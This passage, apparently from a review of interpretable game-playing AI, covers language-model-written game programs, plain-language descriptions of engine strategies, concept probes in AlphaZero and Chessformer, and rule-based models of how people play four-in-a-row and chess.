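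With the better of two language models, the final programs won an average of 68 per cent of games against ten opponents, and 62 per cent against the five they had not met during development. A competing method that used a fixed set of opponents won 78 per cent against familiar opponents but only 34 per cent against new ones. Readable rules can therefore be fitted too closely to particular opponents, just as the five tic-tac-toe rules work perfectly unless the opponent opens in a corner. One program from the project came first in a 2026 competition with real vehicles and third in the simulated version.

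The language model added some look-ahead that the original strategies did not have. One routine tries 23 directions for a boat and simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each. Other additions were ordinary rules, such as keeping a boat in the same role once it is deep in enemy territory. The researchers didn't test a program without the look-ahead, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from it. The programs are also 500 to 1,700 lines long, which makes them hard to understand as a whole.

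### Engine strategies in plain English

A person needs a shorter description of a strategy than a program, which can follow a thousand lines of code. Cui and colleagues tested whether a few sentences can describe an engine's strategy well enough for someone else to play it.

The researchers used 100 puzzles from Lichess. For each, Stockfish 16 produced a small tree containing its best moves and up to three strong replies by the opponent at each turn. A language model turned the tree into a short description, and a language model then tried to solve the puzzle using the description. They used two models from OpenAI, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

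A description could do well by covering only the most likely line, so the test also included other replies. At each turn, the researchers tried up to three of the opponent's best moves and continued with the one the player handled worst. The score is Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning from the final position. The descriptions in the table are all by o3.

| Help given to the player | Score with o3 as player | Score with gpt-oss-120b as player |
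|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description of concrete lines | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Description of concrete lines and keywords | 0.793 | 0.509 |
| Description of concrete lines, revised after criticism | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Raw tree of moves | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish playing the puzzle itself | 0.877 | 0.877 |

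Keywords made no clear difference to o3, since the drop from 0.622 to 0.611 is well within the variation between runs. A description of concrete lines closed three quarters of the gap between o3's unaided play and Stockfish's, and the raw tree closed nine tenths of it. The weaker model gained 0.125 from keywords, perhaps because it would otherwise have missed even the general idea, and 0.385 from concrete lines.

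The weaker model's score rose further, to 0.475, when o3 expanded the keywords into a description. This doesn't test the concepts alone, because o3 also suggested moves, and its suggestions could be wrong. In one puzzle, Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king, but both models recommended capturing with the queen. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the keyword descriptions, o3's score fell to 0.519, which was worse than with no help.

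Adding keywords to the concrete lines usually didn't help either. The language models mostly wrote out the moves and then added the concepts at the end. Cui and colleagues had hoped the concepts would shorten the descriptions, as a coach might say "win the queen with a fork" instead of listing every reply.

Prose did save space in other ways. In one puzzle, going from one opposing reply to five increased the tree from 3 moves to 11 but only roughly doubled the length of the description. The models sometimes saved space by leaving out whole branches, though, which is risky if the opponent chooses one of them.

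The player also needs some skill to use the instructions. In 50 Chinese chess positions, o3 scored 0.083 without help, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the raw tree, while the engine scored 0.651. The tree contained the engine's replies to the strongest opposing moves, so o3 should have come close to the engine's score by following it. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 may have treated the tree as a hint and still relied on its own judgement.

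### Thirty students and a children's book

Cui and colleagues repeated the test with 30 university students and 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's explanation and ten with o3's description of the engine's lines.

| Opponent's replies | No help | Book's explanation | o3's description | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
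| Expected reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Worst of up to three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of explanation helped. The students did slightly better with o3's descriptions when the opponent played the expected moves, and slightly better with the book when the test included other replies. These differences are small compared with the variation between students' scores (standard deviation about 0.12), so they are only weak evidence that either kind is better. When o3 played, it scored higher with its own descriptions than with the book in both tests, so a language model is not a reliable substitute for human readers.

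The book's explanations were usually much shorter. In one puzzle, White gives up the queen for a knight and wins the queen back with a knight fork. Chandler explains this in one sentence that gives the moves and names the tactic. The description by o3 takes several sentences, adds two other replies and calls the captured knight a pawn.

No student received keywords alone, so the study doesn't show how much people gain from them. A chess player who hears "fork" may know what to look for and find the move quickly, even if o3 gains nothing from the same word. The keywords were also just labels, with no advice about when a fork works or how to prepare one.

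The puzzles favour specific instructions because each lasts only a few moves and has a best move much better than the alternatives, which leaves little room for general judgement. A principle such as "put rooks on open files" is useful mainly when several moves are reasonable and none wins by force.

A description of concrete lines also works for only one position, so a player who had memorised 100 of them would still need help with the next puzzle. A heuristic is less exact, but a player can use it in thousands of games. Cui and colleagues measured how well words convey a calculation that an engine has already done. A fair comparison with coaching advice would require teaching players general principles and then testing them on new positions, including quiet ones.

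### Language models as chess players

A general-purpose language model can also write out its reasoning and use it to choose a move. If such a model played strong chess, its written reasoning might seem an ideal source of understandable rules.

Models from 2025 were still unreliable at this. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested a range of them on 3,500 questions of five types and found persistent weaknesses in all five. The easiest type covered basic rules, such as which moves a piece can legally make. The other four were recognising tactics, solving short puzzles, estimating Stockfish's score and picking the expert comment that fits a position.

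According to Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model had yet reached the level of competition players by reasoning in words. They considered o3 the best reasoning model at chess because it had won a 2025 tournament between language models. An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, has an estimated rating of about 1,700, but it writes the next move without reasoning. These results don't cover models released in the second half of 2026, and they probably understate how well the newest ones play because general-purpose models have improved so quickly.

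Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tried to teach chess to a small language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it first on examples, then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers. One set of examples explained a search in words, including why the program could ignore certain moves. Training on these made the model worse, perhaps because they were mostly stock phrasing and contained few moves. Examples that gave only the best move, or a line of best moves followed by a score, worked much better. The final model outscored gpt-oss-120b, which is many times larger, on several of their chess tests.

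The two successful kinds of example affected the model's explanations differently. After training on single best moves, the model chose good moves but gave reasoning that didn't match them. It played about equally well when trained on whole lines, and its reasoning was consistent with its moves. So a sensible explanation from a strong player doesn't establish that the player used it. One check is to give the explanation to someone else and see whether they find the same move, as Cui and colleagues did with their descriptions.

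A model that explains its moves accurately might still not be playing by heuristics alone. Before each move, it can write out lines such as "if I take, Black recaptures", which is a form of look-ahead. To test its general principles separately, a researcher would have to stop it from calculating variations, both in its written reasoning and inside the network.

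## Chess knowledge in networks that coaching vocabulary misses

A chess network may learn to recognise passed pawns without being taught what they are, because passed pawns help to predict who wins. If most of the network's knowledge consists of such familiar ideas, coaches already have the words for it. But a program built from coaching advice will lack any ideas the network relies on that no coach has named, and tuning the program will not add them.

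### Finding human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers look for familiar ideas inside a network with a concept probe. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researcher picks a concept that a program can compute from the board, such as whether a player has both bishops, and fits a simple formula that predicts it from those numbers:

$$\hat c = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_nz_n + b$$

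The z's are the network's numbers for the position. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on one set of positions and measures accuracy on another, without changing the network. The formula has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept itself from the location of the pieces.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and programmed 116 more, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. A concept counts as learned only if probes predict it better from the trained network than from either of these.

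Many concepts passed. In a longer, 2021 version of the paper, a probe halfway through the trained network accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Probes were also good at detecting whether a player could capture the enemy queen or was facing mate in one. They did worst on pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. This may be because the probes used as few of the network's numbers as possible and could miss information spread over many squares.

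Among the largest errors were 12 positions that the probe rated much higher for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange because its search will complete it, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture.

The concepts appeared in an order a coach would recognise. Many became much easier to detect around step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, and the network settled on standard opening moves between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material poorly, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. In his view, the next version handled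 king safety better, and the one from step 128,000 evaluated more accurately which attacks would succeed.

McGrath and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's own evaluation from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the fitted piece values came close to the traditional ones after 128,000 training steps. When they used six terms from Stockfish, material mattered early, while mobility, king safety and threats gained most of their weight after step 32,000. The term for imbalance, which covers combinations of pieces such as two bishops, ended up with almost no weight.

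These weights show which concepts go along with a high evaluation, but the main text gives no overall figure for how closely the six terms together reproduce that evaluation. The 75 per cent measures how much of Stockfish's score a probe can recover from the network. It can't be used to judge how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six terms capture, because AlphaZero could contain everything in Stockfish's evaluation and a great deal more.

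### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe can succeed even if the concept has no effect on the network's moves. Open files, for example, are more common when few pawns are left, so a probe for open files might partly be detecting the number of pawns. A network can also contain information that its later layers don't use.

We can rarely change one concept in a chess position while keeping everything else the same, which makes it hard to test whether that concept affects a network's move. For example, if an attacked queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger also exposes the king to check.

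Researchers can instead change the network's internal numbers. Sandmann and colleagues did this to make a Leela network less cautious, and it solved more puzzles. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a way to find the direction in a network's numbers that corresponds to a concept. In a longer 2023 version, they tested the method on strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece, using 100 puzzles per theme. When they pushed AlphaZero's numbers slightly in a theme's direction, it solved more of that theme's puzzles. The improvement was largest for the themes whose directions were most accurate on new positions.

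So some concepts with ordinary names do influence the moves. Neither experiment measured what share of a typical decision they explain.

### Searching for ideas without names

Probes detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test. When McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, the probes' accuracy for most concepts stopped rising about halfway through the network. They concluded that the later layers were either choosing the move or computing things the researchers had not tested for.

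To look for chess knowledge that coaching vocabulary misses, researchers had a program divide the activity in each layer of the network into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. Some patterns in the early layers were easy to interpret, such as one in layer 3 that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

Schut and colleagues searched for unnamed ideas by comparing lines of play. Suppose AlphaZero's search prefers a quiet queen move to a direct attack. The program records the network's numbers at each step of the preferred line, z⁺, and of a rejected line, z⁻. It then looks for weights v that satisfy

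$$v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{at every step } t$$

The program chooses the solution with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero. The result works like a score for some unknown quality that is higher throughout the preferred plan. For plans that avoid something, the program reverses the inequality. It also adds rejected lines that branch off later, so that fewer solutions fit by chance.

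The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that the network had learned late in training. They then filtered the candidate ideas in two ways.

First, a concept had to be teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the stronger teacher. The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

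Second, a concept had to be new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than on the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

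The second filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It is weaker evidence that no human knows the concept, since a grandmaster may know a plan that rarely appears in tournament play. The two sets of games also differed little overall. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer.

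### Teaching four grandmasters

The 2023 version names the four grandmasters who tried to learn the surviving concepts: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

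| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for this average and this split between gains and losses. The gain is probably still real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

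It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have realised that the puzzles had surprising answers and started looking for unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players this strong look for such moves anyway. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have settled this, but the researchers used that control only for the student network. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

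One of the puzzles shows how hard the concepts are to put into words. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, following the usual advice for the opening. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoked Black's pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

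The point of that plan is easy to state in a sentence, but it is hard to say what the plan has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. In one of them, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues accept that the common element is not obvious. They suggest that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses "to achieve strategic and prophylactic goals", where prophylactic means preventing the opponent's plans. That description fits a good deal of strong chess and is too broad for a programmer to turn into a feature.

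Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four. If that improvement is real, a person can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge from a few examples, as pupils learn what "harmony" means. A program built from stated rules can't use knowledge conveyed only through examples.

### Motifs that start with a name

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) takes the opposite approach, requiring every idea to have a description from the start. In its method, BinProp, a language model proposes a motif with a name, a one-sentence description and a short Python function that returns yes or no for any position. BinProp then tests the motif on 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. For example, "Ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of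 the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.

A motif is added to the list only if its gap is more than one point. If it overlaps too much with a motif already on the list, only the one with the larger gap is kept. The language model receives the results and makes another attempt, for 100 rounds.

To explain why one move is better than another, the program has Stockfish continue the game after each move. It then picks the motifs that best separate the two groups of resulting positions, preferring motifs with a large gap in general. This should avoid explanations like "Black has a pawn on d6", which may happen to separate a few examples but doesn't show why a move is good.

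Press and Golubev tested the explanations on 100 positions from master games. For each position, the program chose its motifs using eight sample positions, and the researchers checked them on 24 others. Eight of the 24 followed the better move, eight followed the weaker move, and eight began with the better move but included a later mistake that gave away the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on its worst group, so a motif that always gives the same answer can't score well.

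The table compares BinProp with asking the same language model for general motifs. It shows the four models with the best results in Go, where the researchers used the engine KataGo instead of Stockfish.

| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
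| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |

BinProp improved the scores of all eight models tested in both games, but the scores are still low. A function that answered at random for each position would average about 35 per cent, higher than any of them. Random answers are a strange comparison, though, because a real motif often holds in nearly all or almost none of the positions that follow from one starting point, and then it scores close to zero. An average of 30 per cent can therefore combine some very good explanations with many failures. Two motifs that came from asking directly scored 87.5 per cent.

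The researchers also compared BinProp with an earlier method by Jaechang Kim and colleagues, which uses concept probes on a Leela network to choose what a commentary should mention. The earlier method scored 5.1 per cent with Fable 5 as the language model. In one position its commentary correctly mentioned a centralised knight, but this didn't separate good continuations from bad ones. The comparison favours BinProp somewhat, because the researchers had to translate the commentary into code to score it.

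Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 48.5 to 70.9, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time.

Press and Golubev also ran a test that comes closer to measuring playing strength, although it did not involve playing any games. They drew many sets of ten motifs and turned each set into a small evaluation function by adding up the motifs with fitted weights, as in Shannon's formula. Sets that scored better on the explanation test also matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

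Most of the motifs would be familiar to a coach. Material and the bishop pair appear in most of the models' lists, and one of Opus 5's motifs describes pieces stuck defending or blocking passed pawns. A few are more unusual. Another of Opus 5's motifs applies when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. In Go, one motif compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties, the empty neighbouring points that keep a group from being captured.

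A motif with a short name can still be a complicated rule. Fable 5's "concrete target" can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, so a player can't tell from the name alone what to do. Such mixtures may not be necessary, since Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs and Opus 5 used a single idea in 20 of its 30, yet their chess scores were almost the same.

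### Thousands of features in Chessformer

Monroe and colleagues again looked for vocabulary inside a network, a version of Chessformer they had trained to predict human moves. They fitted a second model, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the network's computation using 8,192 separate features. Ideally, only a few features are active in any one position, so that each has a recognisable meaning. To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the positions that activated it most strongly. Because Chessformer keeps separate numbers for each square, they could also see where on the board the feature was active.

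Many features matched forks and pins and were most active on the squares involved. Others made no sense from the positions alone but became clear once the researchers saw which squares were most active. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, which is a reasonably fair sample because their order is arbitrary.

This is a weaker check than Press and Golubev's. A feature that responds most strongly to forks may also respond, less strongly, to many positions without one. Ruling this out would require turning the label into a test and measuring how well it predicts the feature's response to new positions. The main text does not report such a measurement. The network also learned from human games, so finding human concepts in it is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero.

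### Missing words or too many patterns?

Coaching vocabulary might miss some of the chess knowledge in networks because nobody has named it yet. Chess players have added useful terms before, such as "prophylaxis", which Aron Nimzowitsch made standard in the 1920s and coaches now teach as a skill. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that some of AlphaZero's ideas are compact enough for people to learn, and a good name and definition might make them easier to teach.

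Alternatively, the knowledge may consist of a huge number of small patterns, each useful in only a few positions. Every pattern could then be put into words, but no one could learn them all. Even if all 8,192 features in Chessformer had accurate labels, the list would be far outside Michie's "human window".

BinProp's results slightly support this second possibility. Fable 5's second proposal, a positional advantage when material is level, contributed 18.7 of the 29.6 percentage points in its final score, and the other 99 rounds together added only about 11. In GPT-5.6 Sol's run, 55 of the 100 proposals failed because they barely distinguished better positions from worse ones. So a few broad ideas may cover most of what is easy to put into words. But the language models could also have run out of good proposals while good chess concepts remained.

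The clearest example of many narrow rules inside a network comes from Othello, a game in which players trap lines of enemy discs between two of their own and turn them to their own colour. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being given the rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by interpretability researchers, describes how the network keeps track of the board. Many of its neurons applied rules to just a few squares. One neuron responded when a player had just moved on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares were occupied, but not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers could not exclude a more general procedure, but their best guess was that the network had only a large collection of such rules.

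Othello-GPT predicts which moves are legal, not which are good, so the finding has little bearing on strategy. But it does show that knowledge stored as many small patterns in a network can still have a short description. Everything those neurons did follows from the rule about trapped discs, which takes one sentence to state and which the researchers knew before they looked inside the network. Nobody knows whether a similar rule underlies AlphaZero's unexplained patterns.

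## Rule-based models of how people play

AlphaZero's unexplained patterns matter less to a psychologist who wants to predict an ordinary player's next move than to someone who wants a program to win, because ordinary players don't know these patterns either. A short list of rules therefore has a better chance of predicting how people play than of producing strong play.

### Ten numbers for one player

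In the version of four-in-a-row that psychologists at New York University use, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board. The first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so nobody can memorise it, but a beginner can see from the rules which patterns are useful. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues model a player who scores positions with a weighted sum:

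$$V = w_0\Big(\sum_{\text{own}}\frac{1}{d}-\sum_{\text{opp}}\frac{1}{d}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\big(c_{\text{own}}\,n_i^{\text{own}}-c_{\text{opp}}\,n_i^{\text{opp}}\big)+\varepsilon$$

The first part rewards pieces near the centre, where d is a piece's distance from the centre. The second counts four patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. Unfinished patterns count only if there is still room to complete them. The multiplier c is a constant C for the side to move and 1 for the other side, because a player with three in a row can win at once on their own turn but can be blocked on their opponent's. The last term, ε, is random noise.

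To choose a move, the model follows these steps:

1. With a small probability, play a random move and skip the remaining steps.
2. Pick some patterns at random, each at a particular place on the board, and ignore them for the whole decision.
3. Go to the end of the best line of play found so far, score every legal move there, and discard those that score too far below the best.
4. Update the scores of the earlier moves by minimax.
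5. Stop with a fixed probability and play the best move found. Otherwise return to step 3.

Step 2 produces some blunders like those people make. Suppose three in a row is worth 5 points and four in a row 20, and the model discards any move more than 4 points below the best. Playing Black, the model can complete a line for 20 points or build a second three elsewhere for a total of 10. Normally it completes the line and wins. But if it is ignoring four in a row on that line, the winning move scores about zero, so the model discards it and builds the second three.

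Ten numbers describe each player: five weights, the constant C, the cut-off for discarding moves, and the probabilities of stopping, ignoring a pattern and moving at random. The researchers estimated these numbers for 40 people from some of their moves, then predicted the others. The model was right 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a random guess among 25 empty squares. Observers who watched short stretches of play could tell the model from people only 55.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Comparisons with 22 alternative models showed that the features, the search and the ignored patterns were all needed for good predictions.

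### What changes with practice

Another 30 people played five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points, give or take 26. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Changes in the weights lowered the players' ratings by about 7 points, and about 15 points remain unexplained. The estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the experiment.

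So these players improved without learning better principles, perhaps because they had little left to learn about which patterns matter. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, who started with worse weights, the weights improved too. The researchers expect chess experts to differ from beginners in their features as well, because many useful chess features are far from obvious. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that chess experts have knowledge they can't put into words.

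*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead. The two may be hard to separate. In one position from a memory test, experienced players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row 84 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for newcomers. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognise patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time, and so plan further ahead.

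How far ahead people plan is uncertain. The model fits people best when it looks four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, but players report looking less far. Part of the reason is that the model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has settled. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth is lower, but it still increases with practice.

Readable numbers are useful even as estimates, because each one stands for a different way of playing badly. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* uses the game to study which parts of planning get worse after damage to a region at the front of the brain.

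### How predictable are people?

A score of 40.8 per cent sounds poor, but nobody can judge it without knowing the noise ceiling. If 60 per cent of players in some position choose one move and 40 per cent another, the best possible model names the first move and is right 60 per cent of the time. Over many positions s, the ceiling is

$$\text{mean over } s \text{ of } \max_m\, p(m\mid s)$$

where p(m | s) is the share of people who would play move m. Researchers could measure these shares directly if many people faced each position. In four-in-a-row, most positions after the opening occur only once, even in a collection of more than ten million games.

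A neural network avoids this problem by combining information from similar positions. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) used 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million users of the mobile game to train and test 25 networks with 5 to 80 layers. They made the networks larger until doing so hardly improved the predictions. On games held out for testing, the largest network predicted 41.7 per cent of moves and the rule-based model 34.9 per cent.

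The network typically gave a higher probability than the rules did to the moves people played. The average of −log p, where p is that probability and lower scores are better, was 1.87 for the network and 2.17 for the rules. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 15.4 per cent for the network and 11.4 per cent for the rules.

The rules did worse here than in the laboratory partly because the same ten numbers were used for all 1.2 million users. But the network wasn't given the player's identity either, so individual differences can't explain why it did better than the rules. A network given that information might well beat 41.7 per cent, which estimates the ceiling only for predictions from the board alone. Even for those predictions, the figure is a lower limit, because a better network could exceed it.

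A network's estimate of the ceiling may also fail on new tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models of various sizes to predict choices in psychology experiments. The average scores of eight models differed by only 0.028 on the same −log p measure for familiar kinds of experiment, as if they had all reached a ceiling, but by 0.244 for new experiments.

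### Finding errors worth fixing

The moves that the rules predicted worst are an unreliable guide to repairing them, because many were moves no theory should predict, such as a player overlooking an immediate win. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose comparing the readable model with a network instead of with the raw data. "Regret" refers to errors that the model could have avoided.

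Let f be people's true tendency in some situation, y the behaviour observed, which is f plus noise, and g the readable model's prediction. Then

$$\text{mean of }(y-g)^2=\text{mean of }(f-g)^2+\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This has the same form as the variance test for features. In a large collection, the biggest individual gaps between y and g are mostly noise. Replacing y with the network's prediction h removes that noise but brings in the network's own errors:

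$$\text{mean of }(h-g)^2=\text{mean of }(f-g)^2+2\,\text{mean of }(f-g)(h-f)+\text{mean of }(h-f)^2$$

The network is the better guide when the last two terms add up to less than σ². This will happen with enough training data, because h gets closer to f.

Agrawal and colleagues compared a readable model with a neural network on 15 million answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The readable model added up a value for each person or animal and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its largest error on the raw data came from a dilemma in which 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent made that choice. The readable model had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8, so the problem was probably in the data.

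The largest gaps between the readable model and the network revealed a missing rule. People spared humans over animals even when the humans were crossing illegally and the car had to swerve, but the model's penalties for illegal crossing and swerving together outweighed the higher value it gave to humans. The researchers added a rule for this and repeated the process. After four rounds, the readable model's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's.

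### Repairing the four-in-a-row model

Kuperwajs and colleagues used the same method on their game. They sorted positions by how much the network's probabilities differed from the model's, inspected the largest differences by hand, and added three mechanisms to the model, one after another.

The first was a preference for opening in a corner, especially the upper left. There is no strategic reason to play there, but many users did. Adding the preference improved the predictions very slightly.

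The second concerned defence. The rule-based model often failed to block an opponent's immediate threat and built something promising elsewhere. People made this mistake much less often. A blocking move may create no pattern for the player who makes it, so it scored low and the model discarded it before evaluating the opponent's reply. Scoring moves by their patterns and discarding poor ones are both reasonable rules, but combining them caused the mistake, as happened with the five rules for tic-tac-toe. Adding an explicit weight for the opponent's immediate threats corrected this and produced most of the improvement.

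The third was for "phantom features", such as three pieces in a row at the edge of the board with no room for a fourth. People sometimes built or blocked these useless patterns. Giving them a weight corrected the predictions for the positions that had suggested the idea but made others worse, so the predictions did not improve overall.

The best version, which used the first two mechanisms, closed about a tenth of the gap in −log p (0.031 of 0.300). This raised the typical probability of the move played from 11.4 to 11.8 per cent.

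In the Moral Machine, the repairs closed the whole gap in accuracy. But that gap was only 1.2 percentage points, and the first round of repairs added six contrasts, such as young against old, that the survey's designers had built into the dilemmas. Four-in-a-row has no such built-in list. The remaining nine tenths of its gap might consist of many small habits or a few undiscovered mechanisms, and three attempts are too few to tell. At least one remaining error looks easy to state. When a game begins away from the centre, people keep playing near the existing pieces, while the model predicts moves toward the middle.

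### Games people have never played

Beginners at an unfamiliar game have had no time to form habits, so simple rules might describe their play better. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, using 121 variations on tic-tac-toe. The games differed in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row and other rules, and in some, completing a row lost the game.

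The "Intuitive Gamer" model looks one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, then chooses at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. It judges whether a game is fair by simulating about six games against itself and averaging the results.

The researchers asked 238 people to judge the likely outcomes of games after reading only the rules. The model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their average judgements from game to game. The estimated ceiling was 82 per cent, which the researchers obtained by splitting the participants into two groups and using one group's averages to predict the other's. A version with deeper search and more elaborate features, based on the four-in-a-row model, accounted for 65 per cent.

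Another 302 people then played some of the games for the first time. The Intuitive Gamer typically gave their moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and it was the best of three models in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model predicted moves only slightly better than one that moved at random. Late in a game, with fewer moves to consider, deeper search predicted people's moves about as well as the Intuitive Gamer did. The Intuitive Gamer did worst in games where completing a row loses.

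Stated rules came closer to a noise ceiling here than in any of the other studies, but the task made this easier. All the games belong to one family, whose goal directly suggests which features to use. The 81 per cent also refers to averages over many people, which are easier to predict than one person's next move.

The same kind of model can test whether players use the look-ahead they describe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row and extracted the lines of play from their written reasoning. A model that scored the positions just after each candidate move predicted the language models' choices better than one that worked back from the deeper positions they had written out. The opposite was true for people. A written calculation may therefore have little to do with the move that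 follows it, at least for these language models, most of which date from 2025 or earlier.

### Human moves in chess

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared Maia, its own set of networks trained on human games, with limited versions of the chess engine Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation at the time. The paper divided Lichess players into nine rating groups and used about 500,000 positions from each, leaving out the opening moves and moves made in a hurry. The table gives each program's best result in any group.

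| Program | Rating group it matched best | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 ply | 1,900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 plies | 1,900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 15 plies | 1,900 | 41.1% |
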